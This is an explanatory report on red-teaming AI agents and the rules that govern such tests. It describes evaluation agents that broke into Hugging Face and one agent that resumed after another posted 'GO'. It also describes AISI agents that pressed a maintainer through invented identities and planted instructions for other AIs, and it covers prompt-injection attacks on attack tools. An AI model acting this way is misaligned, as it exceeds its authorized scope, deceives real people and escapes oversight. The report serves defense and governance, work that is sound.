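| July 10–13 | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
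| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI recognized its part in the attack nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems, and nearly two months after its own staff first saw related behavior. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Victims normally can't know an attacker's intent during an attack, so they have to respond as if the attacker were a criminal.

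The June decision looks like the most damaging mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the responders had already found the improvised message board the agents were using. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage didn't know about the board or understand its importance. The information didn't reach the people deciding whether to resume the evaluations.

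The independent review is unlikely to settle questions about the May sighting, the June alert or the July 5 response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only July 7 to 13, so their 91-page analysis concentrates on what the agents did during the break-in. The public account of the earlier events comes mainly from OpenAI.

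OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away copies of it. It removed the overloaded service from that research environment and paused some training of new models while it strengthened security. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's response to the incident also includes developing AI attackers to test the isolation of its research systems continuously.

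OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had made the monitors better at catching this behavior after studying the incident, so the comparison favors them. An alert also wouldn't have been enough unless somebody was willing to act on it, as the events of June 27 showed. The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly than a better monitor does.

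### The AI Security Institute's incident

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes how the institute compared two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and asked each agent to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data.

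In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Those shares aren't a fair comparison of the models, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

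In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and planted instructions where other AI systems might read them. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects and that in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented a worse result.

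The agents didn't have to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look impossible to complete the task within its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

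The behavior began on July 25, but the first alert came on July 28, and AISI stopped everything within an hour of it. The institute's general security monitoring had detected unusual traffic leaving its systems. No one had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding this monitoring, along with tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Its other evaluations already had tighter limits on network access.

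AISI still can't tell to what extent the agent believed it was acting in the real world. Anthropic had a similar problem in its own cases. Its prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models treated much of the contrary evidence as part of the exercise. Telling models this may be worse than telling them nothing if it turns out to be false.

Searching old records for such incidents isn't reliable either. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in among them, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

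### What carries over to tests of safeguards

The OpenAI and AISI incidents both happened during capability evaluations, which tested how well agents could hack when assigned to do so. Neither organization was testing the safeguards of an agent in everyday use. When the insurer sends 40 prewritten emails to a replica, nothing in the test can seek out another target. The rates from these incidents therefore can't be used to predict how often such a test would go wrong.

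The incidents become more relevant as the attacker gets more freedom. If the insurer gives an AI attacker a command line, a network connection and an order to obtain a refund by any means, the test is much closer to what OpenAI and AISI ran than if the attacker can only rewrite the body of an email.

The problem of impossible tasks probably also applies to the insurer's automated attacker. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, 22 percent of the total, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. As the insurer's defenses improve, its attacker will more often have a goal that it can't reach by any permitted route. The agents in these incidents tended to go furthest beyond what was permitted in that situation, so the attacker needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI has begun rewarding models in training for stopping safely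 or reporting that a task is broken.

Instructions help, but they shouldn't be the only limit. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, its normal instructions and harness cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100 or more. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker leaves its scope in one run out of 50, and better instructions reduce that to one in 5,000. An insurer that ran the attacker 800 times a night would still have an incident about once a week. The true rates are probably much lower for a narrow task, but running the attacker on a network that can reach only the replica would prevent nearly all such incidents at little cost.

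### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

A dispute from October 2026 involves Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency that used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays a Washington Post report that the agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages between employees.

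Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained some business contacts and basic account records, but Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. The 12-hour figure therefore excludes those days, although a criminal who failed the same way could also have tried the suppliers.

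The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them under published conditions. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

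These accounts don't identify the rule in question or include a record of what the agents did, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, benefits if the result looks dramatic, and Anthropic benefits if it looks modest. The weakness seems to have been real. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though many companies struggle with this.

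凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that the company cut off access the same day. It stopped using the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

Suppliers complicate the scope of any test. An insurer that authorizes an attack on "our systems" may not have decided whether this includes a payroll service run by another company, and may have no right to authorize an attack on that service. An AI attacker can reach it in minutes. Cathedral and Anthropic also disagreed about what had happened. A complete log of the agents' actions that both could read might have prevented this disagreement. The insurer could require its testers to send every action through a recording system that the insurer controls.

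### Attack tools as targets

An AI attacker is an agent that reads untrusted text, so whoever controls the system it attacks can use that text to attack it back. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) audited 12 popular open-source attack agents, including ARTEMIS. It assumed an adversary who controls the system being tested, knows nothing about the tester or the tool, and wants to take over the tester's computer.

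The researchers used each tool's default settings, but turned on any optional protection it offered. Even so, most of the tools did badly:

| What the adversary could do | Tools affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Run code in the area where the tool carries out its commands | 12 |
| Turn the tool against targets of the adversary's choice | 12 |
| Steal secrets, such as the keys to the tester's AI accounts | 11 |
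| Compromise the tester's own machine | 10 |

Some of these results depended on outside conditions that the researchers considered likely. ARTEMIS and STRIX were the only tools for which they found no reliable way to reach the tester's machine.

Three of the tools had no isolation, so an adversary who deceived the model immediately gained access to the tester's computer. The other nine ran commands inside a container, which is meant to separate a program from the rest of the machine, but seven of those still led to a compromise. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to weak separation between a tool's parts and to parts that had more access than they needed.

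The initial deception worked almost every time, even with recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Pasquini and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume that the model will behave maliciously, and to design the rest of the system so that it can do little harm. This goes further than David C's advice to plan for a confused model, and it doesn't depend on anyone solving prompt injection.

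In the typical tool they describe, an "orchestrator" runs the model, stores the results and decides what to do next, while a "worker" carries out the commands and is usually the only part that contacts the target. For the insurer, isolation would therefore mean running the worker on a separate machine that can reach only the replica. Least privilege would mean keeping the account keys, earlier findings and company passwords off that machine. The insurer should also delete the worker after each test and start the next test from a clean copy, because an intruder may try to stay on the machine between tests.

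The insurer owns the system it is attacking, so it is in less danger than a reader might infer from the audit's headline figure. A stranger would first have to get hostile text into the test, which could still happen if the insurer copied real emails into its replica for realism or ran the tool on the live system. The audit covered only open-source tools, so it isn't evidence about commercial ones, although a buyer could reasonably ask a vendor the same questions.

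Attack agents can also get bad instructions from each other. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. Some agents that read the board refused to take part. An organization that runs several attack agents at once should keep them from exchanging messages unless it has a reason to allow it.

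Pasquini and colleagues also argue for strict isolation because it limits accidents. Isolation that keeps a tool from doing much damage when an adversary controls its model also keeps it from doing much damage when the model makes a mistake.

### Criminal use of security tools

Criminals were using professional testers' tools long before those tools contained AI. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product released in 2012, lets a red team imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Unlicensed copies spread, and Cobalt Strike became one of the most common tools in ransomware attacks. More than a decade after its release, Fortra, which owns the product, and Microsoft went to court together to shut down servers running those copies, and police in several countries took down hundreds more in 2024.

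Attackers can also steal a tool that its developer never meant to sell. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had stolen the programs its red team used to test customers' defenses. FireEye said that none of the programs exploited previously unknown flaws. It immediately published several hundred countermeasures to help other organizations detect or block them.

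AI changes who can use such tools and how fast. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. The group relied mostly on ordinary security software that anyone could download, so the new element was the model operating it. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, much as ARTEMIS reported a failed login as successful. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified the organizations and improved its detection.

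Someone who downloads a published attack tool saves months of work, and an AI model can now supply much of the skill needed to use it. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt cooperating groups of AI agents like those that entered Hugging Face, and to use them more skillfully. These risks do not necessarily mean that researchers should stop publishing attack tools.

The usual reply is that attackers will get the tools anyway, while defenders who follow the rules won't have them. Hugging Face had this problem during the July attack. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on their own computers also kept the stolen credentials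 inside the company.

That is good evidence that restrictions can hamper defenders, but it isn't quite evidence for publishing attack tools, since Hugging Face needed a model to read records. The company also contrasted its position with that of an attacker bound by no usage policy. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models, whose restrictions OpenAI had removed for a test.

The published remedy for this problem is selective access. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' hacking abilities. Such programs suit established security teams, but a small company may not have applied before it is attacked. Hugging Face advises organizations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it. This advice depends on someone releasing such models, which criminals can also download.

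The audit of attack agents can help both defenders and criminals. The deception that endangers a tester's computer can also stop a criminal's AI attacker, and Pasquini and colleagues used it to build BlackSea, a free defensive program. But a criminal who reads the audit can learn to build an attack tool that is safer to run.

The case for publishing is strongest for general testing frameworks such as PyRIT or RAMPART, because skilled attackers can write similar tools themselves, while many companies never would. The case is weaker for collections of attacks that work against current products. A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw can report it to the developer, as OpenAI did with the flaws its agents found, and publish after the developer has fixed it. A successful prompt injection, however, may have no complete fix, and some work on many models, so publishing one may endanger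 agents its author has never heard of. Researchers can publicly describe the kind of attack and its success rate, and share the exact text only with developers who can act on it.

The insurer's regression tests include emails that once worked against its own agent, and the results show which ones still do. Like FireEye's programs, that collection would be worth stealing. The insurer should keep it away from the systems it tests, limit who can read it, and plan how to replace the affected safeguards if the collection leaks.

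## Permission, independence and legal duties

The insurer can attack its replica of the agent largely on its own authority, as long as the replica can't reach anyone else's systems. A test on the live agent needs agreement from the other companies that own parts of the live system. Regulators have detailed rules for simulated attacks on banks' live systems, but hardly any for simulated attacks on AI agents in use.

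### One email, three companies

An authorized tester sends the insurer's live agent another email asking for an invented customer's code word. A cloud company hosts the insurer's inbox, so the email first passes through that company's servers and spam filter. The insurer's software then sends the text to the model's developer, which runs the model on its own computers. The model requests the customer's record, the insurer's lookup tool allows or blocks the request, and a draft goes to the clerk.

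The email has crossed three companies' systems, but only the insurer knew it was a test. The cloud company might block the tester's address. The developer's misuse detection might suspend the insurer's account, which would leave real customers waiting for replies.

Someone senior enough to be accountable for the consequences has to authorize the test on the insurer's behalf before it starts. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and only a person entitled to control access can give permission. The engineer who maintains the agent may not have that authority.

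Cloud companies often permit security testing in advance. Microsoft's published rules let customers run penetration tests on their own cloud systems without asking, but forbid them to overload a service, access other customers' data or send phishing emails to Microsoft's staff. Such rules don't settle whether a customer may attack a language model that another company supplies. Developers' terms often forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, sometimes with an exception for approved testing. One planted email is unlikely to cause trouble, but the insurer should get the developer's written agreement before it sends thousands of attacks. If the insurer rents its claims software from another company, it needs to check that contract too.

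A test that uses an invented customer needs no real customer's consent. In shadow mode, however, the agent reads real emails, so data protection law applies to the test as it does to any other use. The insurer would probably rely on its legitimate interest in security rather than ask every customer for consent, and it would have to show that the test used no more personal data than necessary.

The clerk is a harder case, since a clerk who knows about the email will read that day's drafts more carefully. The insurer could tell all staff that it sometimes runs such tests and promise not to punish anyone who misses one.

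### Rules of engagement and safe harbor

Rules of engagement are the written limits of a test, which everyone involved agrees to before it starts. According to a 2008 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, they give testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking for permission again. They are especially important when the attacker is automated, because it won't pause to request permission.

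The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains one of the most complete published sets of rules for testers, covering tests on financial firms. The testers' plan must list the techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. Testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical service, and they need authorization before adding a system to the scope or disclosing results. They must report progress at least once a week.

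A small team inside the firm manages the test, and its leader can suspend it if data or important services are at risk. The rules also call for "scope and date kill switches." For an automated attacker, that could mean software that blocks connections to any address outside an agreed list and shuts down automatically on a set date. After the test, the testers remove any malware and hidden access they installed, securely delete the passwords they obtained, and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. This cleanup deserves as much attention as the other steps because OpenAI's agents left administrator accounts behind.

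The insurer could fit the rules for its single email on one page. They would name the invented customer, the tester's address and the permitted hours, and set the code word as the only goal. They would also list two people who can stop the test and a contact at each supplier. If a real customer's details appeared in the draft, the tester would stop, keep the record and call one of those people.

Outside researchers often have no contract with the organization they are testing. The organization can publish a safe-harbor policy, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its conditions. Since 2020, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has required civilian federal agencies to publish such policies. Under its template, agencies treat good-faith research that follows the policy as authorized, and researchers must stop and report as soon as they encounter sensitive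 data.

The template also excludes systems that belong to an agency's vendors, because an agency can't waive another company's rights. A researcher could therefore follow the insurer's policy exactly and still break the law by testing the cloud company's servers. Cathedral reached Anthropic's business data through a supplier's software, where a safe-harbor promise offers the least protection.

### Threat-led penetration testing of financial firms

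Threat-led penetration testing is a red-team exercise based on research into who is likely to attack a particular firm and how. UK financial regulators have run a program of these tests, called CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. The European Commission modeled its detailed rules under DORA on TIBER-EU.

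The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the UK program, and the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) sets out the main duty under DORA.

| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Those the regulators select, mainly ones important to the whole financial system | The most important banks, payment firms, exchanges and insurers, among others |
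| How often | When regulators ask, sometimes after an incident. Firms can also volunteer | At least every three years, though a regulator can change the interval |
| Which systems | Live systems behind important services | Live systems behind critical or important functions |
| Who knows beforehand | A small control group, the hired companies and the regulator | A small control team, top management, the testers, the intelligence company and the regulator |
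| Who reads the results | The firm and the regulator. The public gets a yearly summary across firms | The firm, including its defenders, and the regulator |

Most companies that use an AI agent to answer email will never have to undergo these attacks. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains that DORA covers a wide range of financial firms but requires only a few of them to be tested this way. An insurer normally has to be tested only if it has more than €1.5 billion a year in premiums, has more than €10 billion set aside for future claims, and passes at least one higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums. A regulator can still excuse a firm that passes these thresholds if its risks don't justify a test.

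Under DORA, the regulator notifies the firm, which has up to six months to submit a detailed scope. An outside company then typically spends about four weeks researching likely attackers and what they could find out about the firm. The firm selects at least three attack scenarios, and the testers attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up," such as access to an internal network, so they can still test what lies behind a strong outer defense.

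The defenders aren't supposed to know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Afterwards they learn what happened, and within ten weeks they and the testers replay the attack together. The firm then sends the regulator a plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

At the end, the regulator confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. A firm can receive this confirmation even if the testers reached all their goals. A pass mark would encourage firms to choose an easy scope.

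DORA also requires a financial firm to ensure that any supplier within the test's scope takes part, and the firm remains fully responsible for complying with the law. If a test could harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier itself can hire the tester, and several financial firms can share one "pooled" test. A similar arrangement might suit insurers that depend on the same model developer, although each would still have to test its own permissions and staff.

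The European Commission's rules have no provisions specifically about AI agents, but a firm could include an agent that can pay claims as one of the systems behind a critical function. The rules also allow one scenario to involve a forward-looking or fictional threat, and a hijacked agent would be an obvious choice.

### Recurrent but not continuous

These tests recur, but they are too slow to count as continuous testing. If a firm took the full six months to define the scope, four weeks for the research, the minimum 12 weeks for the attack, and the full 18 weeks allowed for the reports and repair plan, the exercise would last about 60 weeks, not including time for the regulator's approvals. An agent that changes as often as Goose could go through about 150 versions between tests three years apart.

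More frequent tests would be expensive and dangerous. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The European Commission warns that attacks on live systems can cause crashes, lost data and service interruptions. Defenders who faced a 12-week attack every few months would also be hard to surprise.

DORA therefore also requires simpler tests. *Digital operational resilience testing*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains that financial firms must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year and after major changes or incidents. These tests can be as simple as a vulnerability scan. The guidance describes threat-led tests as "very resource-intensive."

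A commentator in Professional Security similarly criticizes CBEST exercises as "limited point in time assessments", even though 13 of them identified 469 successful tactics, or about 36 each. The commentator wants firms to combine them with automated testing of their controls. That seems right for AI agents too, because a nightly test can catch a change in permissions within a day, and a long, secret exercise can show whether staff would notice a patient attacker.

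### What AI rules require

A duty to test a system before release or to monitor it is easy to confuse with a duty to attack it while it is in use. A company can do the required testing and monitoring without ever staging an attack on its live agent.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. They apply to the model, so they don't cover the permissions an insurer gives its agent.

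Developers who sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to evaluating models before release, monitoring them afterwards, and normally updating their report on their most capable models at least every six months. They also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The code calls for red-teaming of systems in use, but mainly to prevent theft of the developer's model.

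The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as pricing life and health insurance. The supplier must test the system before anyone uses it, and both the supplier and the organization using it must monitor it afterwards. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. The rules don't specifically require repeated simulated attacks, and an agent that drafts replies and issues small refunds probably isn't a high-risk use.

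Data protection law may matter more to the insurer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version require organizations, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing the security measures that protect personal data. An agent that reads claims records handles such data. An insurer that had never tested its agent by attacking it might struggle to show that its testing was adequate, although the law doesn't require the tests to be attacks.

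In its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, the US agency NIST advises organizations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. Private companies don't have to follow the framework. In early 2026 NIST asked the public for evidence about securing agents and began an initiative on standards for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give more specific advice, recommending regular red-team exercises against agents, but following it is also voluntary.

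Under a US executive order from June 2026, developers can let security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models before release, but the order gives the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also covers the period after release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory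 requirements.

The companies set dates at a meeting on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

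Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. An auditor who starts on December 31 will have worked for only a month when the board committee meets. The published commitments don't specify whether an auditor would test the controls by attacking them or by reading documents and interviewing staff.

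| Rule or guidance | Test before release | Monitor in use | Attack a system in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for the most important financial firms | Tests after major changes | Required | Required at least every three years |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Required | Required | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Required | Required | Not specifically |
| Data protection law | Not specifically | Not specifically | Regular security tests, but not necessarily attacks |
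| NIST's 2023 framework | Advised | Advised | Regular tests advised, but not necessarily attacks |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary review | No | No |
| White House accord | Monitoring during training promised | Promised | Outside audit promised, method open |

DORA is the only one of these that clearly requires firms to attack systems in use, and this requirement covers AI agents only if a firm or its regulator puts them in scope.

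### Who should do the testing

A developer that tests its own model benefits from good results and can't see how customers have set up their agents. An organization that uses an agent can see its own setup, but the manager who approved the agent may not want to discover that it gives away money.

DORA allows many firms to use their own staff as testers, but the staff must have worked there for at least a year and the firm must have a policy on conflicts of interest. An outside team must carry out every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. The insurer could adapt these rules by running its own nightly attacks and hiring outsiders once a year to attack the agent and review the nightly tests.

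Paid vendors have conflicts of interest too. A vendor that wants another contract may soften its criticism, while one that also sells safeguards may exaggerate the danger. Under the EU rules, the company that researches a firm's attackers can't also work for the firm's defenders during the test. An insurer should be similarly wary of buying a filter and its test from the same vendor.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tool tests models from many developers. An insurer that used the tool to compare OpenAI's model with Anthropic's would therefore be relying on a tool owned by one of the two developers. Ownership doesn't prove that the tool is biased, and OpenAI said it would keep the tool open source, so outsiders can inspect the code. But Promptfoo might be slower to add attacks that work especially well against OpenAI's models, which would be harder to notice.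 The insurer should also check what its tests send to Promptfoo's servers, because a description of its agent's weaknesses is sensitive.

Running some of the same attacks with a second tool would help, but AI companies own many of the alternatives, including PyRIT (Microsoft) and garak (Nvidia). Still, two tools with different owners are unlikely to share a commercial bias.

Bug bounties bring in people whom the organization didn't choose, but the organization still decides what is in scope and which findings earn a reward. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack its agents only if they work at least half of the time. This makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten. A criminal who sent ten emails using such an attack would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

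A lack of bounty reports is also weak evidence of security, since it may mean that nobody looked. Google uses its reward program to find new attacks for its catalogue, which is probably a better use of a bounty than treating it as proof of security. The insurer wouldn't want strangers attacking an agent that can read real claims, but it could give them access to the replica.

### Publishing the results

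Published results, such as Block's account of Pale Fire, let other organizations check for the same weakness and let customers compare suppliers. They also let outsiders find mistakes in the testing.

One argument for keeping test results secret is that attackers can use them before anyone has repaired the faults. Another is that publicity could make the tests worse. If a bank knew that its customers would read the findings, it would have a reason to choose an easy scope and cautious testers.

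CBEST offers a sensible compromise in which regulators see the detailed results and publish an annual report of lessons from several firms. The Bank of England (2024) says these reports are meant to benefit the whole UK financial sector. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) notes that the latest edition adds no new regulatory expectations. That edition found that firms often failed to keep their systems securely configured, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Other firms can act on that finding and it reveals very little to an attacker, but customers can't learn which bank did badly.

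Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI agents in use. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the published commitments don't include a promise to release those reports.

Governments are starting to hear about tests that go wrong. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force has told AI companies to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first "action" to an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. Incident reports are useful, but they leave out the much larger number of tests that find a weakness without harming anyone.

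Insurers could share those findings with each other. If one discovers that its agent follows instructions hidden in scanned letters, it could use a regulator or trade association to tell the others about the weakness and the fix within days, without releasing the letter or its own name.
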